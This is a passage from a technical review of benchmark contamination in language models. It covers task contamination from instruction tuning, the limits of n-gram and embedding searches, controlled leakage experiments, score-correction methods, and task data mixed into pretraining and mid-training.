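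Other models have also scored in the high forties or above on MMLU without MMLU questions in their tuning data. Flan-T5, tuned on the data that *The Flan Collection* describes, scored 53.7 zero-shot with 11 billion parameters. T0++, which is the same size and had trained on ARC and RACE, scored 46.7, about the same as the 30-billion-parameter Max. Both started from T5, which was pretrained for much longer than OPT, so the comparison can't show how much any one source contributed to Max's score. For Max, MMLU is a cross-dataset test at best.

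### Datasets from before and after the training date

OPT-IML's tuning tasks are public, but many developers publish neither their pretraining nor their tuning data. Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination in such cases. They tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven open ones, on 16 classification datasets. Nine datasets predate 2021, and the other seven date from 2021 to 2023.

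Li and Flanigan compared each score with a majority baseline, the score a program would get by always giving the dataset's most common label. In their tables, models beat this baseline zero-shot in about half of the 136 cases where the dataset was older than the model's training data, but in only 7 of the 56 cases where the dataset was newer. They report that the difference is statistically significant both zero-shot and few-shot, and conclude that many models had trained on examples of the older tasks.

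To address the possibility that newer datasets are harder, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K, and measured a model's accuracy on each dataset after finetuning on it. This accuracy had no relation to release year (R² = 0.001).

That check is useful, but it measures how hard a task is to learn from labelled examples, not how hard it is zero-shot. A model finetuned on FOMC learns from those examples what counts as a "hawkish" or "dovish" statement, while a zero-shot model must rely on the prompt and its earlier training. SST-2 needs less explanation because its labels only mark film reviews as positive or negative. Two datasets can therefore be equally easy to learn from examples and still differ greatly in how much the prompt alone conveys about the task.

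Many of the lowest scores also occur because models don't answer in the expected format. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 0.3 on SST-2 zero-shot and 91.7 with a few examples. SST-2 has two labels of nearly equal frequency, so a score of 0.3 almost certainly means that the model hardly ever wrote either label in the expected form. Several open models scored below 5 on two newer datasets for a similar task, classifying sentiment towards people and organisations in the news.

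Those two datasets, called NewsMTSC, allow a closer check because they came out in 2021, which makes them newer than some models' training data and older than others'. OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA have training data from after the datasets' release, yet scored only 2 to 3 on them zero-shot. Fairseq MoE and GPT-J, whose data is from before 2021, scored 0 to 4. For these models, the chance to train on the datasets made no visible difference. However, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA may never have trained on them, since a published dataset isn't always included in a training corpus.

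The 192 cases aren't independent either. They come from only 16 datasets, and three of them (CREPE, FOMC and NewsMet) are newer than every model's training data. If those three are hard to do from a prompt, all twelve models will appear to get worse after their training date. The four models with the oldest training data also supply half of the 56 newer cases but only about a quarter of the older ones. Li and Flanigan partly addressed this imbalance by comparing older and newer datasets within each model, and the difference remained significant.

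They also considered whether instruction tuning could explain the rise in GPT-3's scores, but rejected this because, between davinci-001 and davinci-002, scores rose on the datasets from before 2021 and fell on the later ones. Their tables support this pattern only for zero-shot prompts, where scores fell on five of the seven later datasets. Few-shot scores rose on five of the seven, in one case from 44.9 to 73.8. Three of the five zero-shot losses were on datasets released before OpenAI collected davinci-002's training data, where contamination would be expected to raise scores.

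### Examples found in the tuning data

Alpaca and Vicuna have public tuning data small enough to inspect. Li and Flanigan searched it for typical phrases, such as "entailment", and read the matches to see whether they contained an input and its answer. They then compared each model with untuned LLaMA. For RTE, the results at 7 billion parameters were:

| Model | Examples found | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Average change from LLaMA |
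|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | – | 63.2 | 48.0 | – |
| Alpaca | 0 | 54.9 | 62.5 | +3.1 |
| Vicuna | 33 | 60.7 | 71.8 | +10.6 |

Vicuna's zero-shot score on RTE fell, so its average gain comes entirely from the few-shot test, in which LLaMA had scored below the majority baseline of 52.7. If practice on 33 entailment examples had caused the gain, the zero-shot score should have risen at least as much. Vicuna may have gained something from its tuning data, but the RTE result doesn't show an inflated zero-shot score.

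The test also has only 277 items, so a score near 60 has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. The margins printed with the results are only about 3.5 points, apparently because the calculation used the variance instead of the standard deviation. Alpaca's gain of 3.1 points could easily be chance. The 7.5-point gap between Alpaca and Vicuna probably isn't, but the two models differ in all their tuning data, not only in those 33 examples. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by adding test material to one copy of a model and not to another.

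The pattern over all the datasets is stronger evidence than RTE alone. The average score rose in all five cases where Li and Flanigan found more than one example of a task, and in four of the 18 where they searched and found none. Three of the five cases are Vicuna's results on RTE, WNLI and QNLI. Li and Flanigan searched for the same word to find examples of all three tasks, so the three cases may well share examples. On CB, also an entailment dataset, Vicuna's average fell by 23 points, although on only 56 items.

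Alpaca's tuning data included eight examples of the SST-2 sentiment task, and its zero-shot score on the task was 87.3, compared with LLaMA's 57.8. With solved examples in the prompt, both models scored about 93, so LLaMA could evidently already judge sentiment. The eight examples are task contamination, but they seem to have fixed a format problem, possibly by teaching Alpaca which words to answer with.

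### Extraction and exact matches

Where the tuning data was secret, Li and Flanigan asked the models to write training examples for a task. davinci-001 could do this for three of the nine older datasets, davinci-002 for six, and davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 for all nine. They take this as a sign that contamination grew from version to version.

A copied training example would be good evidence that a model had trained on a task, but Li and Flanigan accepted any valid example of the task. A capable model can invent a pair of sentences for an entailment task if it has read a description of entailment, so better models should pass more often whether or not they trained on the task. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that base models' failures are uninformative, because these models can't reliably follow the request for examples. The method also missed the SST-2 examples that inspection had found in Alpaca's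 data.

The study took the 56 cases with newer datasets and removed the five where the model could write an example of the task. The remaining 51 showed no sign of contamination, and the model beat the majority baseline by a significant margin in only one of them. This is weak evidence about how a capable instruction-tuned model performs on an unfamiliar task, because few of the 51 cases involve such models. The five removed cases were FOMC and NewsMet results from the three most capable GPT-3 models, including all three models' results on FOMC, where each had beaten the baseline. Only 7 of the remaining cases involve those models, while 31 involve base models, many of which failed to produce a valid label.

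Their last method was a form of membership inference (working out whether particular data was used in training) on the SQL dataset Spider. They withheld the description of the database, so the model had to supply the table and column names, and counted how often its query exactly matched the original. Models with more exact matches also scored higher on the ordinary version of the task. The correlation is strong, though the paper reports 0.88 as R in the text and as R² in a caption.

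An exact match on an unusual column name is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the dataset. But many databases use names like "student" and "age", and a model that is better at SQL will guess more of them, so skill could raise both numbers. Li and Flanigan concede they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from contamination.

### How later work has used the result

Later papers have adopted both the term and the finding. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt, cites the gap between older and newer datasets as strong evidence that contamination is common. It also cites a separate 2024 survey that reported contamination levels of 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. Nwadike and colleagues use Li and Flanigan's definition of task contamination. The finding has been influential, but these citations don't answer the objections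 about difficulty and format.

The inspection results and the public task lists of models like OPT-IML-Max show that evaluation tasks get into instruction data. How much this changes zero-shot scores is much less certain. Measuring the effect would take an experiment like the one proposed for RACE, with copies of one model tuned with and without the task. New test items wouldn't be enough, because a model tuned on RTE should also do well on new RTE pairs.

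## How overlap with test data is searched for, and what the search misses

Before tuning a model, developers can compare the instruction data with their benchmarks and delete whatever matches. This catches many verbatim copies but few reworded ones. It also can't detect training on different examples of the same task.

### Three ways to compare texts

Exact matching is the simplest method. A program converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation and any prompt wording, then checks whether a whole test item is identical to a whole training example. It misses copies that differ by even one word.

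N-gram matching looks for shorter runs of shared text, where an n-gram is n tokens in a row. *Tmax* (2026), on training models to use a computer terminal, describes the common version, which slides a 13-token window along each training text and flags the text if any window also occurs in a test item. Other developers require a certain share of the item to match. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses 5-grams and measures the fraction of the test item's tokens that fall inside a match, with a threshold of 0.3.

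Embedding matching can find similar texts that share no wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The program then computes the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and flags pairs above a threshold, which is 0.85 in *Optimsyn*. The difficulty is that two texts on the same subject also score high. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, had a language model judge pairs of training and test items. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates by their definition.

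Some developers now combine these methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses n-grams and embeddings only to select suspicious pairs of training examples and test items. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then checks whether the training example in each pair gives away the test item.

### A 13-gram check on one item

The invented RTE item from earlier pairs "The bridge, which opened in 1932, closed for repairs in spring" with "The bridge opened in 1932". Without punctuation it has 16 words, so it contains 16 − 13 + 1 = 4 windows of 13 words. The first is "the bridge which opened in 1932 closed for repairs in spring the bridge". A verbatim copy in the tuning data would match all four.

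Suppose the tuning data contains this version: "Repairs closed the bridge in spring. It had opened in 1932", again paired with "The bridge opened in 1932". The facts and the answer are the same. But the longest run of words the two versions share is "the bridge opened in 1932", which has five words, so neither a 13-gram check nor an 8-gram check finds anything. A 5-gram check finds the run, which covers 5 of the item's 16 words, or 0.31, barely over the threshold in *Optimsyn*. If the paired sentence is changed to "The bridge dates from 1932", the 5-gram check finds nothing either. Shorter n-grams also cause more false alarms, since any article about the bridge might contain those five words.

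A search can miss an item even when its wording is unchanged. The COPA item about the bomb has 13 words, six in the premise and seven in the two alternatives. FLAN's template puts a question between the premise and the alternatives, while PromptSource's puts the word "so" there. The two versions share at most ten words in a row, even counting the answer, so a 13-gram search would not match them.

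### What developers have searched for and found

Iyer and colleagues used a very sensitive test, computing the share of examples with any 13-gram in common for every pair of a tuning task and an evaluation task. They then manually examined the roughly 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the evaluation examples overlapped before deciding whether to remove a task. They kept pairs that shared only a broad source, such as Wikipedia, and had unrelated answers. Removing every flagged task without this review would have discarded many harmless ones, because so many datasets draw on the same sources.

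Searches in other languages also raise false alarms. For *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, a search flagged Quranic verses, hadith and standard instructions that occur in both the benchmarks and thousands of ordinary documents. One passage matched 11,485 documents. The developers reviewed the matches and excluded these before removing anything.

The developers of the 2022 Flan collection removed whole tasks instead of matching passages. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) reports that they dropped 44 tasks related to MMLU. They also took MMLU tasks out of the collection's Super-NaturalInstructions part. The presence of MMLU tasks there strengthens the suspicion that OPT-IML-Max, which also drew on Super-NaturalInstructions, trained on MMLU questions. Removing a task by name removes all its examples, however they are worded,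 but only if someone recognises that the task overlaps with the test.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues searched for overlap by matching 8-grams, because they had found embeddings less useful. They treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in an evaluation. In some cases they kept the dataset and deleted only the matching examples. Deleting examples that overlapped with HumanEval shrank one set of coding instructions by 3.5%. Under the 2% rule, a dataset can match up to 26 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and still count as clean. If all 26 answers went from wrong to right as a result, the score would rise by only 2 points, but several datasets just under the limit could together raise it by more.

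In a November 2026 audit, Chanda and colleagues compared 6,072,160 examples from 309 tasks, including FLAN, T0 and Tülu 3 data, with six benchmarks. They found no exact duplicates. On five of the benchmarks, fewer than 1% of the items shared a 13-gram with the training data. On the sixth, a set of hard problems from MATH, 275 of 1,324 items (21%) did. Chanda and colleagues note that repeated templates and standard mathematical expressions can produce such matches, and they left these cases for further review, so anywhere from none to about a fifth of that benchmark may have leaked.

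They call the decontaminated Tülu 3 data "meaningful risk mitigation rather than proof of zero contamination" because the software retrieves only a limited number of matches per search, so some may remain. This caveat concerns one component of the data, but their own audit needs a similar one. They list a search for paraphrases and translations as the audit's third step but give results only for the first two.

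Researchers also compare dates, which requires no text matching. T0's data came out in 2021, so it can't contain questions written for GPQA in 2023. This works for new questions but not for MMLU-Pro, which reuses questions from the older MMLU.

### Copies that pass the search

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes a way to deliberately produce disguised copies of test items. A language model rewrites an item until a contamination checker fails to detect it. Neither n-gram nor embedding searches detected items translated into another language, and training on the disguised items still raised scores considerably.

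Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for copies of test problems that nobody had deliberately disguised. The search covered all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, after Olmo 3's developers had decontaminated both. Using embeddings and a language model as judge, the team found at least one "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. A 13-gram search would have removed only 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 6% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the published and standard methods the team tried would together have removed 0.6% and 11%, respectively.

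These figures are low partly because semantic duplicates are defined broadly. A training example counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if it poses a more general problem. One MBPP example is a function that flattens a nested list, which is a standard programming exercise. Training on it helps with that test item, but few people would call it a leak. The figures show that n-gram searches miss most closely related material, but not how many of the semantic duplicates are paraphrases of test items.

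The team also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on that benchmark, and they have since fixed the error. A search can therefore miss even exact copies, the kind of overlap it handles best, for instance if someone leaves out one dataset or one benchmark.

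### Leaking items on purpose

To measure how a leak affects a score, researchers train two copies of a model and give test items to only one. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tuned one copy of each pretrained model on general instructions plus some questions from MMLU or TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each leaked question appeared one, three or five times. The clean copy trained on the same number of examples, all general instructions. The table gives accuracy for the clean copy and for the contaminated copy trained on each leaked question three times. Neither copy had trained on the paraphrases or on the questions in the last column.

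| Benchmark and model | Leaked questions | Paraphrases of them | Other questions from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Mistral | 45.1 → 89.2 | 43.4 → 87.5 | 40.6 → 47.5 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 | 57.6 → 92.1 | 56.5 → 90.1 | 54.9 → 66.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 67.0 → 90.5 | 67.1 → 87.2 | 67.3 → 74.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 28.7 → 97.6 | 24.9 → 97.1 | 26.9 → 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | 47.4 → 98.6 | 46.7 → 98.1 | 45.2 → 92.8 |
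| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 55.5 → 97.6 | 53.1 → 95.2 | 57.2 → 88.5 |

Three repetitions of the leaked questions in training raised accuracy on them by 24 to 44 points on MMLU and by 42 to 69 points on TruthfulQA. Rewording the questions hardly reduced the gain, so the models had learned more than the exact wording.

The last column is the most relevant to task contamination. On questions that had not leaked, accuracy still rose by 7 to 12 points on MMLU and by 31 to 59 on TruthfulQA. Most of the inflation on TruthfulQA therefore came from training on that kind of question, perhaps because a model can learn to reject whichever answer sounds like a popular belief. The clean copies were not trained on either benchmark's format, which may account for part of the rise.

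Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, gave the clean model practice too. They tuned Llama 2 on general instructions and 660 training questions from GSM8K, then made a contaminated version by training it further, with five passes over 660 of the 1,319 test questions. The average chance of a correct answer across the whole test rose from about 22% to 54%. If that chance didn't change for the questions that hadn't leaked, it must have risen by about 65 points for the leaked ones. Because both models had practised the task, this is a better estimate of the effect of the leaked questions, although the contaminated model also trained for longer.

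Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, whether the model trained on exact copies or reworded versions. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. The gain on the untouched half could mean that the model got better at reasoning in general, so the team added a related benchmark of detective stories as a control. Accuracy on it didn't rise, but it was a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before tuning. The training answers also contained reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model produced larger gains, so the worked solutions accounted for some of the improvement.

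In a further experiment, the team included reworded MuSR items at a rate of only 4 in 10,000 examples, their estimate of how often semantic duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy on the other MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The estimate can't describe MuSR itself, because the team's search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates of MuSR items.

### Correcting a score after a leak

If a contaminated model is already in use, retraining it may be too expensive. Three papers from 2026 examine ways to recover the score it would have had without the contamination.

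Chai and colleagues keep the question's wording but slightly adjust the numbers that represent it inside the model. A separate network learns which adjustment makes the contaminated model answer like a reference model, usually the base model it came from. For Llama 3, this lowered accuracy on leaked TruthfulQA questions from 98.6 to 53.6, close to the clean copy's 47.4. On leaked MMLU questions, accuracy fell only from 92.1 to 74.1, well above the clean copy's 57.6. Accuracy on the other, uncontaminated benchmark dropped by 1 to 4 points across the models. The method requires access to the model's internals. It is also poorly suited to comparing tuned and base models, because it pulls the tuned model's answers towards the base model's and could remove real gains along with false ones.

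Hou and colleagues question how researchers judge such corrections. The usual measure is the difference between the average scores of the corrected model and the clean one. With one earlier method, LNE-blocking, that difference shrank from 32 points to 2. Hou and colleagues then sampled 50 answers to each question to estimate the probability p(q) that a model solves question q, and computed

Δ(q) = p_corrected(q) − p_clean(q)

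The average of Δ(q) can be zero even if every question has an error, because positive and negative errors cancel out. For LNE-blocking, the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, was 19 points. The same paper proposes a method called RailCap. When the model starts to reproduce its single most probable answer, RailCap makes the next word of that answer no more likely than the second most likely word. This reduced the average error from 38 points to 16, and about 4 of those 16 points could be sampling noise.

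Errors that cancel out may not matter to someone who needs only the average score. But researchers can confirm that they cancel only by comparing the model with a clean copy, and nobody has one for a real contaminated model. The errors may also not cancel in other settings. When the leaked questions were paraphrases, LNE-blocking left all three tested models further from their clean copies than no correction did, by a measure that weights easy and hard questions equally.

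Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers prepare for leaks before training. The developer inserts some test items on purpose, in known numbers, and keeps others out. Comparing the trained model's probabilities for the two groups shows how to estimate, for any other item i, the probability m_i that it leaked. A second model estimates the probability c_i that an uncontaminated model would have answered it correctly. If y_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score over n items is

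(1/n) Σ_i [m_i c_i + (1 − m_i) y_i]

A correct answer with m_i = 0.9 and c_i = 0.4 then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1. A simpler version gives less weight to items that probably leaked and doesn't need a second model.

The team tested this on Hubble, a set of paired models. The two models in each pair had identical pretraining, except that one also trained on test items, with up to 256 copies of each item. The team simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. The table shows the typical error in the score, in points.

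| Leaked items | No correction | Less weight on leaked items | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined formula works well when leaks are heavy and random. If only easy items leaked, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and the correction makes the score much less accurate. A developer would therefore need some idea of which items leaked before trusting the correction. The method takes little work, though, since ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the estimate of m_i, and Wikipedia passages could replace test items.

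An error of 13 points over the whole test corresponds to roughly 44 points on the 30% of items that leaked. An effect that large took at least 64 copies of each item in pretraining. In the experiment by Chai and colleagues, three copies in the tuning data raised accuracy on leaked MMLU questions by 24 to 44 points. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a leak in the much smaller tuning set inflates scores more per copy. Such a leak raises only the tuned model's score, so it distorts the comparison with the base model.

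Spiking covers only exact copies in pretraining. Wei, Li and colleagues also regard any effect of leaked items on other items as generalization and deliberately don't adjust for it, so their method doesn't correct for practice on the task.

### Why no text search can rule out task contamination

The RTE training example about the cancelled match shares no phrase with the test item about the bridge. A search for test items can therefore find no matches even when the model trained on the benchmark's entire training set.

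Some searches ignore text from the benchmark's training set by design. *MixtureVitae* (2025), on an open pretraining dataset, describes listing the test set's 13-grams and then removing every one that also occurs in the benchmark's training set. This avoids false alarms from shared boilerplate, and it makes sense if the aim is to find leaked test items. But it also means that no 13-gram from the training set can trigger a match.

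A developer could also search for the training set, but would miss newly written examples in synthetic data. Lowering the embedding threshold enough to catch them would flag a lot of ordinary text, and someone would still have to decide which examples count as the same task, a judgement the cross-task setting also depends on.

### When the training data is secret

Outsiders usually can't run these searches, because few developers publish their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, review what outsiders can do instead. They can give the model a dataset's name and the start of an item, and see whether it completes the item word for word. They can also check whether the model assigns a high probability to even the unusual words in a test item, or a higher probability to the items in their published order than in other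 orders. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique code that a model should be able to reproduce only if it was trained on the benchmark's files.

These checks can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. A developer can train a model not to recite its data, copies of a benchmark often lack the canary string, and some of the methods work only if an item occurred many times in the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues found that detecting a single copy was little better than guessing, even with known leaks to calibrate on.

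Another check is to test a model on newer items. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. Private test sets also help, but then everyone has to trust one organisation that the test is sound. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) suggest publishing questions only as the internal values that a model computes while reading them. A model could answer from these values but not train on them. The proposal depends on translating the values accurately from one model to another. None of these measures addresses task contamination.

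Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers should publish either their training data or overlap statistics for every public benchmark on which they report a score, much as statisticians are expected to report confidence intervals. The responsibility is the developers' because they choose which benchmarks to report and only they can search the data. The team examined the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Nine of the developers gave enough information about overlap, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing an analysis.

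Zhang, Klyman and colleagues accept that published overlap statistics are hard to compare, because developers choose different n-gram lengths and thresholds, and that n-gram searches miss paraphrases and translations. They still consider imperfect statistics better than none. They proposed a standard procedure, but only a few developers showed interest. They prefer the word "overlap" to "contamination" because shared text isn't always a fault.

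For instruction-tuned models, a list of the tuning datasets would often be more useful than an overlap percentage. OPT-IML-Max, for example, trained on RTE, so a report of 0% overlap with RTE's test items could easily have led readers to think the task was new to the model.

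## Pretrained models that have already trained on task data

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows the effect of training on task data only if the base model hasn't already trained on such data. OPT roughly met this condition in 2022. Many later base models have trained on questions with answers, on instructions with responses, or on web text that developers selected because it raised benchmark scores. Instruction tuning raises these models' scores less than it would without that earlier training.

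In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks in training. They don't regard it as cheating. The term is broader than task contamination because it includes choices that add no task examples, such as picking web pages by their effect on benchmark scores.

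### Task data inside pretraining

Developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports in late 2023. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had instruction data in their pretraining mix, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining datasets to look more like question answering.

OLMo 1.7 is the easiest of these to examine, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its data. *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) reports that the model trained first for 2 trillion tokens on a corpus that included Flan data, then for 50 billion tokens on a smaller selection that included all the available Flan data. The finished model scored 52 on MMLU, 24 points above the original OLMo, which had scored close to chance. But Ai2 also filtered the web text more strictly, removed more duplicates, replaced the code data and doubled the context length, so the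 24 points can't all be credited to Flan.

Training on such data overlaps with instruction tuning in a precise sense. If a pretraining document contains a question q followed by its answer o, training raises

log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q)

Instruction tuning raises the second term. A base model that trained on such documents has therefore had some instruction tuning, and has also learned to predict the questions.

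Developers now often concentrate task data in mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as a stage between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate falls. The pool for OLMo 2's mid-training contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues drew up a mix of 100 billion tokens, including:

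- 5.0 billion tokens of Flan and 1.1 billion of Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data;
- about 14 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, much of it multiple choice or reading comprehension;
- about 8 billion tokens of worked reasoning from other models;
- 1.1 billion tokens built from the training set of MATH, with 100 new problems modelled on each of its 7,500 examples.

The first item alone is three times the 2 billion tokens used to turn OPT into OPT-IML. After this stage, the institute trains the model further on long documents and calls the result Olmo 3 Base.

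Ettinger and colleagues kept task data out of the first stage partly because it "tends to have an outsized impact on evaluation results", which would have made it hard to judge their other data. They measured part of that impact by removing instruction data and reasoning traces from the mix. The model averaged 48.8 on their benchmarks for base models without these two categories and 50.7 with them. Including them raised scores in all six groups of benchmarks, most of all in mathematics (43.1 to 48.7). The 1.9-point difference doesn't include the effect of the synthetic question-answering data, which stayed in the mix.

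The choice of mix matters far more than that average suggests. In another experiment, the team compared two mixes. The first was heavy in question answering and had no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The second was heavy in those three and had no question-answering or instruction data. The mathematics average was 27.5 with the first mix and 60.8 with the second. On multiple-choice questions outside science, the first mix scored 78.1 and the second 69.6. Any base model used as a reference point is the result of one such choice.

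Two of their findings show how much format can affect scores. When the Tülu 3 data kept the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, the resulting base model wrote those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. When ordinary text replaced the tokens, it scored 46. Their search also found that all of GSM8K had leaked into the data, yet the model scored better after they removed the leak. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked items and the test.

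Recent technical reports describe similar mixes. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 60 billion tokens, with 40% for logic and reasoning, 30% for coding and agent data, and 30% for general chat. The chat portion, about 18 billion tokens, includes question answering and instruction following. The mid-training data in *EngGPT2* (2026) consists of public post-training and reasoning datasets. *ZGCM-1* (2026) lists question-answering, reasoning and instruction data in all three of its mid-training stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its data is meant to teach "specific, often niche behaviors and skills". *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes question-answering and instruction data as common in mid-training, and notes that the instruction data resembles post-training data.

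Some base models behave as if they had trained on task data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that all the Qwen2.5 base models it tested answered questions like chat models, even without a chat template. One Qwen2.5-Math base model averaged 33.1 over five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 24.2 with Qwen's own chat template. The paper suggests that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions and answers joined into plain text, and calls them "SFT-like". *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models could follow an instruction to put the final answer in a box. It also describes a reinforcement learning method that worked on them but not on Llama 3 base models, whose answers were too inconsistent. It attributes the Qwen2.5 models' behaviour to question-answer pairs in their pretraining data, written by instruction-tuned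 Qwen2 models. The presence of these pairs in the corpus is documented, but their effect on the behaviour is a hypothesis, because neither team could train a Qwen model without them.

Such practice may be one reason why İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues found base and tuned versions so evenly matched.

### Web text chosen for its effect on benchmarks

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark with ordinary web pages. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 among such models because their developers chose the pretraining mix by running extensive trials scored on benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues trained the classifier that rates web pages for Olmo 3 on examples of good text that included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The classifier should therefore give high ratings to pages that read like a helpful answer.

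*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every data selection method has a target, which researchers usually set indirectly by keeping whichever method gives the best benchmark scores. The paper's method, BETR, makes the target explicit. It converts 10 million web documents and the training examples of ten benchmarks into embedding vectors. For each benchmark example, it ranks the documents by similarity, then scores each document by its best rank across all the examples. Finally, it trains a small classifier to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and applies the classifier to the whole corpus.

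A model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection, would need 2.1 times the compute to reach the same accuracy as one trained on pages selected by BETR. The selected pages aren't copies of test questions. Even the top-ranked ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, and the team removed text that overlapped with the test sets. BETR also matched or beat the existing selections when it targeted 39 other benchmarks instead of the ten in the test, so some of the benefit is general. Models trained on pages selected for those ten did best on them, but their broader abilities were somewhat weaker.

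### A comparison of 56 base models

Outsiders can't tell how much task data most base models were trained on, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for its effects in the scores of 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They included only models that the Hugging Face leaderboard classed as pretrained, whose technical reports mentioned no finetuning, and whose number of training tokens was public. They tested each model on MMLU and GSM8K, with five solved examples in the prompt.

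The estimate of each model's pretraining compute, in floating-point operations, is 6 × parameters × training tokens. This gives 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion. The two models also score about the same.

They then divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when reports of task data in pretraining began to appear, and fitted the equation

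A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. The accuracy expected from guessing is r, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four options. The term c_e is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. Below c_e the max(…) term is zero, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit increase in log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. If the equation predicts 45% on MMLU for an older model and θ is 0.07, it predicts 52% for a newer one.

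At equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU (estimated θ = 0.073) and 19 points higher on GSM8K (estimated θ = 0.191). Both differences were statistically significant, with standard errors that allow for similarities within a model family. This matters because 8 of the 20 or so newer models are from the Qwen series.

Next, the team finetuned all 56 models on the same task data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, or about 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, or about 200 million tokens. Each model trained on its data three times. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was half a point or less on both benchmarks and no longer significant. The older models had gained much more, and some had risen from chance to well above it.

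A further experiment deliberately created the gap using only older models. The team finetuned one copy of each model on the task data and left the other unchanged. The finetuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led by. The team expected this because not every newer model had been trained on task data. When the team then finetuned both copies, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

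The adjustment changes how model families compare. As released, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 at every level of compute, and EleutherAI's Pythia models were no better than chance at any size. After equal finetuning, the three families scored nearly the same at a given level of compute. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score available for a given amount of compute also shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

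It also lowered the compute at which models begin to beat guessing on MMLU. Older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations as released, but only 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as many, after further training on 64,000 questions. Many small base models that score no better than guessing on MMLU are evidently held back by something that brief further training can fix.

### Lettered options against plain continuations

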